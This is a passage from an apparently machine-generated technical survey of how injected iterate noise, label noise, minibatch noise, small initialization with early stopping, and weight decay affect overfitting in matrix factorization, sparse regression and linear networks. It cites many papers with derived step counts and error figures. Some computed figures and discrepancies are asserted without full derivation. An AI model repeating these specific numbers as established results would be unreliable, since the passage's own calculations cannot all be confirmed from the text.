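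Iterate perturbation does change the second row. Noise of standard deviation s per entry adds ½s² times the squared length of that row to the average loss, because the row helps predict the off-diagonal entries. The estimate of the missing entry then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2ηs² per step. With η = 0.01 and s = 0.1, it takes about 34,000 steps to fall from 9 to 0.01.

### What the proof covers in noisy recovery

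For a fully observed noisy matrix, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove a bound showing that the orthogonal part of X is pulled towards zero when the penalty exceeds the noise. The bound applies at every X, and so from any initialization, but their convergence theorem also assumes that ‖X₀‖² is slightly below 1, in units where x\* has length one.

This limit protects the signal part of X, which grows on average at a rate of at least 1 − τ − ‖X‖², ignoring small noise terms. If ‖X₀‖² is small enough, this rate is positive from the beginning, so the signal cannot collapse towards the saddle point at zero. Liu and colleagues write that the condition could be relaxed to any starting point within a ball around zero, but they do not prove this.

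The averaged equation for Z suggests that the algorithm doesn't need the restriction, although the proof relies on it. Under that equation, if the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ starts at z₀, above its final value, the squared length of the signal part never falls by more than a factor of about z₀. Meanwhile the penalty removes the orthogonal part, and the signal recovers exponentially. Starting 100 times too large therefore adds a number of steps that is only logarithmic in that factor. This reasoning ignores random fluctuations, which a full proof would have to control.

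The simulations in the same paper support the method only for starts about as large as the solution. Their "large" initialization has independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so ‖X₀‖² is about d, or 30. Since x\* is a vector of ones with squared length 30, ‖X₀‖² is about 1 in the theorem's units, which is right at the limit. In the rank-three simulation, the squared entries of the true factor sum to about 90, three times the sum for the start. For much larger starts, the support comes from the averaged equation.

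### Unequal factors

The earlier paper *Noisy Gradient Descent Converges to Flat Minima for Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence from any start for an easier problem, in which a product xyᵀ of two vectors is fitted to a known rank-one matrix M = u\*v\*ᵀ, with u\* and v\* of length one. The fit is exact whenever x = cu\* and y = v\*/c, for any nonzero c, so there are infinitely many solutions, most of them badly conditioned. The ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature at a solution is max(c⁴, c⁻⁴) + 1, which is 2 for c = 1 and about 10,000 for c = 10.

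Small gradient steps keep ‖x‖² − ‖y‖² constant, so the start decides which solution plain gradient descent reaches. Iterate perturbation removes this dependence. If the Gaussian perturbations of x and y have root-mean-square lengths ν₁ and ν₂, the smoothed loss is

½‖xyᵀ − M‖² + ½(ν₂²‖x‖² + ν₁²‖y‖²) + constant.

Noise in y raises the smoothed loss more when x is long, and noise in x raises it more when y is long. The smoothed loss is lowest when ‖x‖/‖y‖ = ν₁/ν₂, so the factor that receives more noise ends up longer. The product ‖x‖‖y‖ there is 1 − ν₁ν₂, which is the single singular value of M after soft-thresholding.

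For equal noise lengths, ν₁ = ν₂ = ν, the paper proves that x and y come within any chosen distance of the balanced solution, u\* and v\* or both with reversed sign, from an arbitrary start. The proof has three phases:

1. The parts of x and y perpendicular to u\* and v\* shrink, and the noise drives the algorithm away from the saddle point at zero.
2. The gradient of the original loss dominates, and xyᵀ approaches M much as it would under plain gradient descent.
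3. The loss is now so small that the injected noise dominates, and it slowly moves x and y along the set of solutions until their lengths match.

The first and third phases take on the order of 1/(ην²) steps, up to logarithmic factors, and the second takes about 1/η. The proof needs a tiny step size, since one lemma requires η to be at most of order ν¹², which is 10⁻¹² for ν = 0.1. The main lemma for the first phase also assumes that ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² never exceeds 2/ν², so the proof covers more distant starts only when the noise is weaker.

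The clearest experiment used two scalars x and y, the loss (1 − xy)², noise of standard deviation 0.05, steps of 0.01 and a start at (3, 5). For the first 30 to 40 steps, the runs with and without noise looked alike. The ratio x²/y² fell from 0.36 to about 0.004, almost exactly the value expected if x² − y² stays at its initial value of −16. Plain gradient descent then stopped, while the noisy run moved along near the solutions until the ratio reached 1.

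The smoothed loss implies that the noise shrinks the difference by about 0.01 percent per step, so reducing it from 16 to 0.1 takes about 50,000 steps. Approaching the set of solutions was therefore about a thousand times faster than selecting one of them.

The start in this experiment is large relative to the solution, with x² + y² = 34 compared with 2 at the balanced solution. The "large" start in the 20×30 experiments is smaller than the solution. Its entries have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the squared lengths of x and y are only about 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 1 each at the solution.

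The theorem does not show that noise prevents overfitting from any initialization, because the model has exactly the right rank and M contains no errors to overfit. Plain gradient descent recovers the same matrix, and the noise changes only how the matrix's scale is split between the two factors. The paper extends the analysis of the smoothed loss to rank-r matrices with r columns per factor, which again leaves no spare columns, and does not bound the number of steps.

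### Sparse regression from an arbitrary start

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves a generalization result for label noise with a large initialization. The model predicts the sum of vⱼ²xⱼ over d input features, where v is the parameter vector. This is the matrix model restricted to diagonal matrices, so a sparse v corresponds to a low-rank matrix. The true v has k entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The training data are n error-free points with Gaussian features, where n is much smaller than d. Every entry of v starts at α, which can be as large as any polynomial in d.

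From a large α, plain gradient descent is lazy, meaning that it finds the exact fit whose squared parameters v² are closest to their starting values. That fit can be far from the sparse truth. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* shows for a closely related model that, in the lazy limit, the expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the squared length of the true coefficient vector, for any step sizes and any number of steps. With n = 40 data points and d = 100 features, the expected error is at least 60 percent of that squared length.

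HaoChen and colleagues instead use label noise of +δ or −δ, one data point per step, and a three-stage schedule. The table omits logarithmic factors, and ε is the target accuracy.

| Stage | Step size | Number of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/δ | about 1 | Every entry of v falls to 1/d or less |
| 2 | 1/δ² | δ² | True entries come within 0.1 of 1; the others nearly vanish |
| 3 | ε²/δ² | δ²/ε² | Every entry comes within ε of the truth |

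This recovers the true v with probability at least 0.9 when n is of order k² and δ is at least of order α²d². An explicit sparsity penalty needs only about k data points, again up to logarithmic factors. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* lowers the number of data points needed with label noise to order k·log d, using a constant step size and almost any initialization, but it only shows that a small enough step size exists.

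The first stage works because label noise multiplies the parameters instead of adding to them. A one-dimensional version is the random walk v ← v(1 ± η), with the sign chosen by a fair coin. The logarithm of v falls by about η²/2 per step on average, so v almost always ends up near zero, though rare, very large values keep its average constant. With η = 0.1, a typical v after 10,000 steps is about e⁻⁵⁰ times its starting value. Adding Gaussian noise to v instead would give a walk that spreads out without limit.

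In the full model, the noise shrinks the parameters by an amount of order η²δ² per step, but the gradient can increase them by an amount proportional to η. The shrinkage outweighs the increase only if ηδ² is large enough, so the step cannot be too small in the first stage. The step also cannot be much larger than 1/δ, because a single label error could then flip the sign of a parameter, and the proof needs every parameter to stay positive. In the second stage, the step is smaller, so the gradient outweighs the noise on the true entries and the noise outweighs the gradient on the rest.

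The required label errors, of size α²d², are d^1.5 times larger than a typical initial prediction, which has size α²√d. That is a factor of 1,000 when d = 100. With α = 1 and d = 100, δ is at least about 10,000, and reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁰ steps. Much smaller errors and far fewer steps were enough in the paper's experiment, which used δ = 1 and 300,000 steps, with the step size falling twice from its initial 0.01. It had 100 features, 40 data points and five true entries, and every parameter started at 1. Label noise and simulated minibatch noise both led to better solutions than plain gradient descent.

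The theory for after-step noise suggests the opposite. In the limit of small steps, the method is again Langevin dynamics, whose stationary density, if one exists, is proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss and T is the temperature. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when the true v is zero and n is at most d/3, the integral of this function is infinite at every temperature, with probability at least 0.9 over the data, so no stationary distribution exists.

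The reason is that bad solutions take up too much volume. With so few data points, there is a vector with only positive entries that can be added to v² in any multiple without changing any prediction. Equally good fits form a cone of dimension d − n around this direction. The change of variables from v to v² reduces the density by a factor of order R^(−d/2) at distance R, but the cone's volume at that distance grows as R^(d−n−1), so the integral of the density diverges when n is below d/2. In the fully observed matrix model, by contrast, the loss rises in every direction as X grows, so the Langevin density exists, although it favours poor estimates.

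In the experiment, after-step noise made the parameters diverge, which agrees with the theorem, although the theorem concerns only long-run behavior. HaoChen and colleagues did not test iterate perturbation.

They also trained VGG19, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They switched off weight decay and batch normalization to isolate the effect of noise. Compared with training on batches of 256 images, label noise improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, to the same level as training on batches of 26. Gaussian noise added to the weights, at its best-tuned strength, improved accuracy by about 2 points. This is good evidence that the form of the noise matters, but the experiment did not vary the size of the initialization.

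Damian and colleagues came closer to testing a bad initialization in a neural network. They trained a classifier to memorize random labels and then trained it on the true ones, which gave perfect training accuracy but only 48 percent test accuracy. Continuing to train it while randomly flipping each label with 20 percent probability brought test accuracy to within 1 percent of that of a network trained by minibatch SGD from a random start.

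### Minibatch noise and the effective starting scale

Minibatch noise also reduces the influence of the initialization, but how much depends on how fast the loss falls. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies the version of the sparse model that also allows negative coefficients. The coefficient vector is β = w₊² − w₋², squared entry by entry, and all entries of w₊ and w₋ start at α, so β starts at zero.

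Plain gradient descent with small steps reaches the exact fit that minimizes a function depending on α. For small α, this function behaves like the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours sparse solutions. For large α, it behaves like the sum of their squares, which spreads the fit over many features. Pesme and colleagues prove that a continuous-time model of SGD minimizes the same function, but with α replaced by

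α∞ = α·exp(−2η ∫ L dt)

for features of unit variance, where L is the training loss along the run.

The formula follows from the product w₊w₋. This product starts at α² for each feature, and small gradient steps preserve it. An SGD step on one data point, with prediction error e and feature value x, multiplies w₊ by 1 − ηex and w₋ by 1 + ηex. The step therefore multiplies the product by 1 − η²e²x², which is below 1 whether the error is positive or negative. Each error during training reduces the effective starting scale, so slower training gives sparser solutions.

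In an experiment with 100 features, 40 data points and five nonzero coefficients, SGD generalized better than gradient descent from each starting scale. Pesme and colleagues also computed α∞ from an SGD run, and plain gradient descent started from α∞ reached nearly the same solution as SGD.

This mechanism helps least when the initialization is large. In the lazy regime, the loss falls at a rate proportional to α², so the integral of the loss and the shrinkage both go to zero as α grows. Pesme and colleagues expect SGD and gradient descent to reach the same solution in that limit. They observed this in experiments but did not prove it.

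Label noise avoids the problem because its errors do not disappear when the model fits the data. Fresh target errors of size δ reduce the effective scale by a factor of about 1 − η²δ²/2 per step, so reducing it from α to α′ takes about

2·ln(α/α′)/(η²δ²)

steps. In HaoChen and colleagues' synthetic experiment, η was 0.01 and δ was 1 for the first 100,000 steps. By this formula, the label noise alone reduced the starting scale by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, in that time. Too much label noise slows convergence or prevents it, so the user has to lower either the noise or the step size later.

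### Leaving the lazy regime in a two-layer network

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the network aᵀWx, where W has m rows, one per neuron, and a holds one output weight per neuron. The rows of W start with length about 1 and the output weights with size about 1/√m. Ordinary SGD from this initialization stays in the lazy regime when m is large. In the paper, a neuron is lazy as long as its row of W has moved by at most 1/√m.

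Small gradient steps again preserve a quantity, the squared length of a row wᵢ minus the square of its output weight aᵢ. One step with prediction error e changes it by

η²e²(aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ·x)²).

In a wide network aᵢ is small, so the change is usually negative. Label noise keeps e large, and the rows of W shrink. The theorem says that, with high probability, every neuron has left the lazy regime after

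384·√(ln m)/(δ²η²√m)

steps. With 10,000 neurons, η = 0.01 and δ = 1, this is about 117,000 steps. The average change per step suggests that a row shrinks by 1/√m after only about 200 steps, so the constant is probably very loose.

The conditions are severe. The step size must be at most 1/C⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C, and even C = 2 gives a limit near 10⁻²⁹. The true coefficient vector can have length at most m^(−1/4), so the largest allowed target shrinks as the network gets wider.

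The proof also does not follow a single training run from start to finish. The theorem shows that the neurons leave the lazy regime, which takes only a small movement. To show that the rows become very small, the paper replaces the training of the output weights with an artificial random process that jumps between three values. For the final phase, in which the neurons align with the true coefficients, it analyses gradient descent without label noise.

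Experiments support this picture. In a synthetic run that followed the theoretical setup, the rows of W first shrank and then aligned with the truth. For wide convolutional networks trained on 64 images, the loss without label noise stayed close to that of the linear approximation. With label noise, the two losses diverged and the norm of the first layer fell. The losses also diverged with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also takes the gradient at perturbed parameters but perturbs them in the direction of steepest ascent instead of at random.

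### How long the start matters

The time the start takes to lose its influence depends on how the noise acts. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Model | Noise | What depends on the start | Steps until it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed XXᵀ | Iterate perturbation matched to σ | Size of XXᵀ in noise directions | 1/(η√d·σ) |
| Rank-one xyᵀ | Iterate perturbation | ‖x‖² − ‖y‖² | 1/(ην²) |
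| Sparse regression | Label noise | Effective scale α | 1/(η²δ²) |
| Two-layer linear network | Label noise | Length of the rows of W | 1/(η²δ²) |
| Any model that can fit the data exactly | Minibatch | Choice among exact fits | Never, once the fit is exact |

Halving the step size η doubles the number of steps needed with iterate perturbation and quadruples it with label noise. With η = 0.01 and noise of size ν = δ = 0.1, 1/(ην²) is 10,000 steps for iterate perturbation and 1/(η²δ²) is a million steps for label noise.

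Stronger noise shortens the time needed to escape a large initialization, but it moves the solution further from the truth or makes it fluctuate more, so it helps to start with strong noise and reduce it. HaoChen and colleagues reduce only the step size and keep the label noise δ at its initial level, so their total number of steps grows with the fourth power of α. Their analysis of the second stage allows a much smaller δ, so lowering the label noise after the first stage should remove most of the extra steps that a large initialization requires.

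In noisy matrix recovery, the size of the initialization matters much less than the strength of the pull toward zero. The example with d = 100, σ = 0.01, η = 0.01 and a threshold of twice the noise edge shows this. According to the averaged equation, reducing the largest noise eigenvalue of XXᵀ to 0.001 takes about 1,750 steps from X = 5I, 1,710 from X = I and 790 from X = 0.1I. If the observational noise is ten times smaller and the user scales the injected noise to match, the pull is ten times weaker, and the run from X = 5I takes about 9,600 steps.

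## Injected noise compared with small initialization and weight decay

With injected noise, the starting point hardly matters. Plain gradient descent can also avoid overfitting for a while if it starts from a tiny X, because it then fits the strong directions of the data long before the weak ones. Stopping it in between gives a low-rank estimate. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, minimizes the same average objective as injected noise in the fully observed model, but without random draws.

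### How a tiny start delays overfitting

If X starts at α times the identity matrix, each eigenvalue z of XXᵀ evolves on its own, driven by the matching eigenvalue μ of Y_sym. For small steps,

dz/dt = 2(μ − z)z,

where t is the step size times the number of steps. This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Its solution is

z(t) = μ / (1 + (μ/α² − 1)·e^(−2μt)).

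While z is small, it grows like e^(2μt). It reaches half its final value at about t = ln(μ/α²)/(2μ) and then levels off at μ. The growth rate is proportional to μ, so a direction whose eigenvalue is seven times larger emerges roughly six or seven times sooner.

In the example with d = 100, σ = 0.01 and a signal eigenvalue of 1, the noise edge is 0.141. With α² = 10⁻⁶, the signal emerges near time 7 and the strongest noise direction near time 42. The table covers the whole run, using the large-d formulas from that example.

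| Time | Steps at η = 0.01 | Fitted signal eigenvalue | Largest fitted noise eigenvalue | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.003 | below 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1.005 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.005 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.005 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Any stopping time between about 10 and 35 gives an error of 0.010, the same as the best rank-one fit. Injected noise with its threshold at the noise edge gives 0.027, because it also shrinks the signal eigenvalue. The useful period is also visible in the training loss, which falls from 0.50 to about 0.25 as the signal emerges, stays almost flat until about time 35, and then declines slowly to 0.19 as X fits the noise.

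A smaller α lengthens the useful period, but only logarithmically. With α = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, the signal emerges near time 14 and the strongest noise direction near 91. Delaying the noise to time 420 would take an α of about 10⁻²⁶. A larger α makes the best estimate along the run worse, because every noise direction starts with an eigenvalue of α². With α = 0.1, the lowest error is about 0.025.

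The useful period also depends on the gap between signal and noise. A true eigenvalue of 0.2 emerges near time 27, well before the noise. One of 0.1 emerges near time 40, at almost the same time as the strongest noise direction, so no stopping time separates them.

The identity start makes the calculation easy, but *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) also solves the small-step equation for other starting matrices. It finds similar sharp transitions, which move further apart as α shrinks.

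### How the theory developed for exact data

Interest in small initialization began with incomplete but noise-free data. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) reconstructed 50×50 matrices of rank two from 300 random linear measurements. A square factor can fit such data in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent with small steps and initialization near zero still gave good reconstructions, even when it ran to convergence. The nuclear norm of its solutions was close to the minimum among exact fits.

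Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the start shrinks to zero and the steps become infinitesimal, gradient descent always reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The idea is visible with a single measurement matrix A. Gradient descent then gives

XXᵀ = e^(sA) X₀X₀ᵀ e^(sA)

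for some number s that changes during training. If X₀ is nearly zero, s must become very large before XXᵀ can fit the measurement, and by then the top eigenvector of A dominates. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm lies along that same eigenvector.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended the theorem to products of any number of matrices. But the general conjecture is false. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4×4 counterexample with six observed entries, four equal to a large number R and two equal to 1. For R = 100, gradient descent from a vanishingly small initialization reaches a rank-one completion with nuclear norm 20,002, although a rank-two completion has nuclear norm 400.

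Small initialization and weight decay can therefore lead to different solutions. With a very small coefficient, weight decay selects an exact fit with nuclear norm 400. Weak injected noise also avoids the rank-one matrix, because the trace of the Hessian is about 33 times as large there as at the rank-two matrix.

In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) proved recovery for random measurements, which do not commute. They assumed the restricted isometry property, meaning that the measurements approximately preserve the Frobenius norm of every low-rank matrix. The training loss then behaves like the true error on low-rank matrices. The proof shows that the iterates stay close to low rank, so this remains true for most of the run.

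Li and colleagues' guarantee holds from about κ·ln(d/α)/η steps until about 1/(η√(dκα)) steps, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true matrix. As the initialization scale α shrinks, the starting time grows only logarithmically, while the ending time grows like 1/√α. They concluded that early stopping is unnecessary when the initialization is small enough.

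That conclusion depends on error-free data. Without errors, the force that pushes the spare directions outward is proportional to the remaining misfit, so it fades as the fit improves. Errors in a fully observed matrix add a force that does not fade. Each noise direction with a positive eigenvalue grows exponentially at its own rate, so the start and end of the useful period depend on α only through its logarithm.

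Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, allowed any search rank above the true one and explained the earliest steps of gradient descent. While X is near zero, the cubic term in the gradient is negligible, so each step multiplies X by nearly the same matrix. This is approximately the power method, a standard way to compute leading eigenvectors. The random initial X therefore aligns with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data. X then moves away from saddle points and converges quickly to an error floor set by the initialization scale α.

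The error floor falls as a power of the initialization scale α, while the run time grows only logarithmically in 1/α. Adding columns shortens the alignment phase because a wider random initialization overlaps more with the leading eigenvectors.

### Noisy data and the choice of a stopping time

Ding and colleagues extended this analysis to measurements with errors. For m random measurements of an n×n matrix of rank r, gradient descent from a tiny start passes through an estimate whose squared error is of order σ²κ²rn/m. This bound does not depend on the search rank and is nearly the best possible for well-conditioned matrices. However, their theorem requires an extremely small α, below about 10⁻²⁷ even for κ = 1 and n = 50 with its unspecified constants set to 1. They regard this requirement as mainly an artifact of the proof and used α = 10⁻⁶ in their main experiments.

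The theorem shows that a good iterate exists but doesn't identify it. To choose one, Ding and colleagues withhold some measurements from training and keep the iterate that predicts them best. The withheld measurements also contain errors, but these are independent of the training run. On average they add σ² to the validation error of every iterate, so they have little influence on which one is selected. With training and validation sets of similar size, the selected iterate's error is of the same order as that of the best iterate.

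In the simulations, the true 50×50 matrix had a rank between 1 and 20, the factor was square, and the data consisted of 900 training and 100 validation measurements. Each run took 500 steps. Over ten trials for each setting, the selected iterate was about as accurate as the best iterate of the run. The approach also worked on 1,000 noisy entries of the matrix, with α = 10⁻³.

Ding and colleagues also tested holding out data in image denoising with a "deep image prior", in which a neural network fits a single noisy image. The network reproduces the picture before it reproduces the noise. They used a held-out 10 percent of the pixels to select an image from the training run. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 30.15 decibels, compared with 30.20 for the best image of the run. Training on every pixel raised the best value only to 30.68.

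A user can also hold out data in the fully observed symmetric model. Entries (i, j) and (j, i) are independent measurements of the same number, so the user can train on one triangle of Y and validate on the other. Training on one triangle doubles the error of the best rank-one fit. To avoid this increase, the user can choose the stopping time by validation and then rerun the algorithm on Y_sym up to that time.

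The same late overfitting occurs in three-way arrays of numbers. *The power of small initialization in noisy low-tubal-rank tensor recovery* (2026) divides a run on such data into four phases. In the last phase, overfitting, the spare part of the factor grows until the error matches that of a run started from a spectral estimate. The paper's simulation started from α = 10⁻⁷ and ran for 10,000 steps.

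*Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* gives explicit formulas for when the low-rank interval begins and ends. With two factors, the interval ends when the next eigenvalue reaches a chosen fraction of its final value, which agrees with the logistic formula. For the d = 100 example, with η = 0.01, α = 10⁻³ and tolerances of 10 percent, the formulas give an interval from about step 1,760 to step 3,420.

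The formula for the beginning of the useful period contains a term proportional to 1/α, which comes from a worst-case bound. With α = 10⁻⁶, the formulas put the beginning near step 580,000 and the end near step 8,300, so they guarantee no useful period. The logistic solution shows that the actual useful period is longer at that α.

### How small the start has to be

Some proofs require an initialization too small to use in practice. Wind (2025), in *Implicit Regularization Makes Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing Robust to Perturbations*, points out that an earlier theorem for two separate factors needs a starting scale of about (1/(10κ))^(68κ) relative to the solution, which is about 10⁻¹⁷⁷ for κ = 2.

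Wind's theorem allows a moderately small initialization, whose scale shrinks polynomially rather than exponentially with the matrix size and κ. It treats errors in the data, finite step sizes and measurements that change during training as perturbations of one ideal path. The final error is about κ times the largest perturbation, plus a term that vanishes as the initialization scale goes to zero. The guarantee applies after a specified number of steps, so the user still has to stop at the right time.

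How much a smaller initialization improves accuracy depends on the model. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, studied regression with each coefficient written as a difference of powers of two parameters, and measured how far gradient descent ends from the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. With squares, this distance shrinks like α^(1−ϱ), where α is the initialization scale and ϱ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. With cubes or higher powers, it shrinks in proportion to α.

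In the simulations with noisy data, ϱ was very close to 1. If ϱ is 0.9, a tenfold improvement in the squared model requires an initialization 10¹⁰ times smaller. Label noise helps in this model because it acts like a smaller initialization scale α.

Two recent methods work without a tiny initialization, but they speed up convergence and do not prevent overfitting. In *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the matrix as VΘVᵀ, where V has orthonormal columns that give the directions and Θ is a small symmetric matrix that gives the magnitudes. On noiseless data with more columns than needed, the error of plain gradient descent can shrink no faster than 1/t in the number of steps t. With the new method, the error shrinks exponentially from a random start of ordinary size, and extra columns speed this up. But with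 a square V and a fully observed noisy matrix, VΘVᵀ can equal Y_sym exactly, including its negative eigenvalues, so training to convergence would fit even more noise than it does with XXᵀ.

*Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in the data. Its method updates two factors in turn and rescales each gradient so that weak directions converge as fast as strong ones. The method works from any random start, but its error bound grows with the search rank instead of the true rank. The rescaling also speeds up the noise directions, which removes the difference in speed that early stopping relies on.

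### The simulations of 2022

Liu and colleagues compared injected noise with small starts directly in their 2022 paper. All their simulations used d = 30, 20 repeated runs and 10⁸ steps per run. They covered three problems:

| Problem | True matrix | Injected noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one | x\*x\*ᵀ, with x\* a vector of ones | ν² = 0.4√d·σ |
| Rank three, symmetric | X\*X\*ᵀ, with X\* a 30×3 matrix of standard Gaussian entries | ν² = 0.25√d·σ |
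| Rank three, rectangular model | U\*V\*ᵀ, with U\* and V\* two such matrices | ν² = 0.6√d·σ in each factor |

For each problem, plain gradient descent ran from the large initialization described earlier and from a small one, a random orthogonal matrix divided by 30. The perturbed algorithm used the large initialization.

In the rank-one problem, plain gradient descent from the small start reached an error of 0.9 after about 3 million steps, then began to overfit and ended near 2, like the run from the large start. Gradient descent with injected noise ended at about 0.5. In both rank-three problems, injected noise again had the lowest error, followed by plain gradient descent from the small start stopped at its best point, and then the completed runs of plain gradient descent.

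Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with the lowest true error in each run, which requires knowing the true matrix. A user would have to estimate that point, so 0.9 is a best case for early stopping in this experiment.

The printed variance of 0.1 conflicts with the printed step size, which fits a variance of 0.01. With 0.01, the logistic formula predicts a much better result for the small initialization. The signal should emerge after about 60,000 steps and the strongest noise direction after about 1.5 million, so stopping anywhere between about 150,000 and 1 million steps should give an error of about 0.3, the same as the best rank-one fit. By 3 million steps, the run should have fitted most of the noise.

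The earlier calculation for injected noise gave about 0.6, so the theoretical order of the two methods is the opposite of the order in the simulations. The reported settings do not explain the discrepancy. The simulations support the claim that injected noise prevents overfitting from an ordinary initialization, but they are weak evidence that it beats a run that starts from a very small initialization and is stopped at the right time.

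### Weight decay

Weight decay with coefficient w changes the update to

X ← (1 − ηw)X − η(XXᵀ − Y_sym)X.

This is gradient descent on F(X) + (w/2)‖X‖². With w equal to the threshold τ from injected noise, it is exactly the average update of the perturbed algorithm. In the d = 100 example, both methods therefore give a squared error of 0.027. Weight decay has three practical advantages in this model:

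- The threshold is w, whatever the number of columns. With injected noise of fixed strength per entry, it rises with the width.
- The solution has no random fluctuations, and the algorithm does not need to draw a random matrix at each step.
- Convergence is easier to prove. The update is plain gradient descent on Y_sym − wI, so the theorem of Chou and colleagues applies directly to a start at a small multiple of the identity. It allows steps up to about 0.29 in the example, compared with about 10⁻⁸ in the theorem for injected noise.

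Neither weight decay nor injected noise needs a stopping time. Switching either one off shortly before the end of training lets the signal recover from the shrinkage before overfitting returns.

The low-rank effect comes from the factorization. Fitting a single matrix Z directly, with loss ¼‖Z − Y‖² and penalty (w/2)‖Z‖², would give the solution Y/(1 + 2w), which shrinks every singular value by the same factor and leaves the rank unchanged. With two factors, the smallest penalty for a given product is proportional to the product's nuclear norm, so weight decay subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value.

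*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) extends this effect to matrices that have no factorization. Ordinary weight decay multiplies each singular value by a number slightly below 1, whereas their method subtracts a small constant from it. They tested it with wrong training labels and a fixed run length, assuming no clean validation data were available for choosing when to stop. With 60 percent of the labels replaced at random, it improved final accuracy over ordinary weight decay by up to 17.8 percentage points on a small set of handwritten digits. On four text-classification tasks, it gained up to 4.6 points over a comparable penalty on the change from the pretrained weights.

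These experiments did not include injected noise, and the 2022 simulations did not include weight decay, so neither paper shows how the two compare in practice.

### What randomness adds

In the fully observed matrix model, randomness has almost no effect on the final estimate. The tiny perturbations of Ma and colleagues only help the algorithm leave the saddle point at X = 0, and any nonzero random start does the same.

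Orvieto and colleagues (2023) show that injected noise turns a sparse regression model into the Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. Since efficient algorithms for the Lasso already exist, they write that "one should probably not use our reduction" to solve it. They have a similar reservation about nuclear-norm problems, but note that a detailed analysis would still be worthwhile.

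They see an advantage for injected noise over small initialization in more complicated models. Injected noise gives an explicit penalty without requiring initialization near zero or infinitesimal step sizes, and it does not rely on the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues.

Injected noise does not always have the same objective, on average, as weight decay. In a linear network with two weight matrices, Orvieto and colleagues found that injected noise penalizes the nuclear norm of the network's predictions on the training inputs. Weight decay penalizes the nuclear norm of the product of the weight matrices, regardless of the inputs. The two penalties can therefore favour different solutions when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

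The difference grows with depth. For a product of three matrices, the smallest weight-decay penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/3. Near an exact fit, the penalty from injected noise is approximately a power of the nuclear norm. Two matrices with singular values (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same nuclear norm, so injected noise penalizes them about equally. Weight decay penalizes the rank-one matrix less, because its sum is 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, while the other matrix's sum is 2. A user who wants low rank may therefore prefer weight decay, even in some deeper models where the formula for the noise penalty is unknown.

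The table compares the methods in the fully observed model. The errors are for the d = 100 example, and the entry for early stopping assumes a stopping time within the useful period.

| Method | What the user needs to know | Main cost | How it fails | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, run to the end | Nothing about the noise | None beyond the gradient steps | Fits every positive noise eigenvalue | 0.26 |
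| Tiny start with early stopping | When to stop, from held-out data or a flat stretch in the training loss | Extra steps to grow from near zero, and some data for validation | Overfits if it runs too long; cannot separate a signal that emerges together with the noise | 0.010 |
| Weight decay | The noise edge, to set w | One extra multiplication per step | Shrinks the signal; removes it if w is too large | 0.027 |
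| Injected noise | The noise edge and the number of columns, to set ν | A random matrix per step; very small steps in the existing proof | Shrinks the signal; removes it if the noise is too strong or the factor too wide | 0.027 |

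## Applying the method to rectangular matrices, sparse regression and neural networks

For XXᵀ, injected noise penalizes the nuclear norm, and the penalty gets stronger as X gains columns. Orvieto and colleagues (2023) worked out the different penalties that arise for products of two separate factors, regression with squared parameters, and neural networks. In the first two cases, these reduce to penalties that statisticians already use. In wide neural networks, the same noise makes training fail unless the algorithm perturbs one layer at a time.

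### Two separate factors

A linear network with one hidden layer maps an input vector a with p entries to W₂W₁a. W₁ has m rows, one per hidden unit, and W₂ has q rows, one per output. Put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix A and the targets in the columns of a q×n matrix T. The loss is

F(W₁, W₂) = (1/2n)‖W₂W₁Aᵀ − T‖².

If A is the identity matrix, the task is to fit a fully observed rectangular matrix T.

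Now perturb both factors with independent noise matrices E₁ and E₂, whose entries have standard deviation s. The predictions become

W₂W₁Aᵀ + W₂E₁Aᵀ + E₂W₁Aᵀ + E₂E₁Aᵀ.

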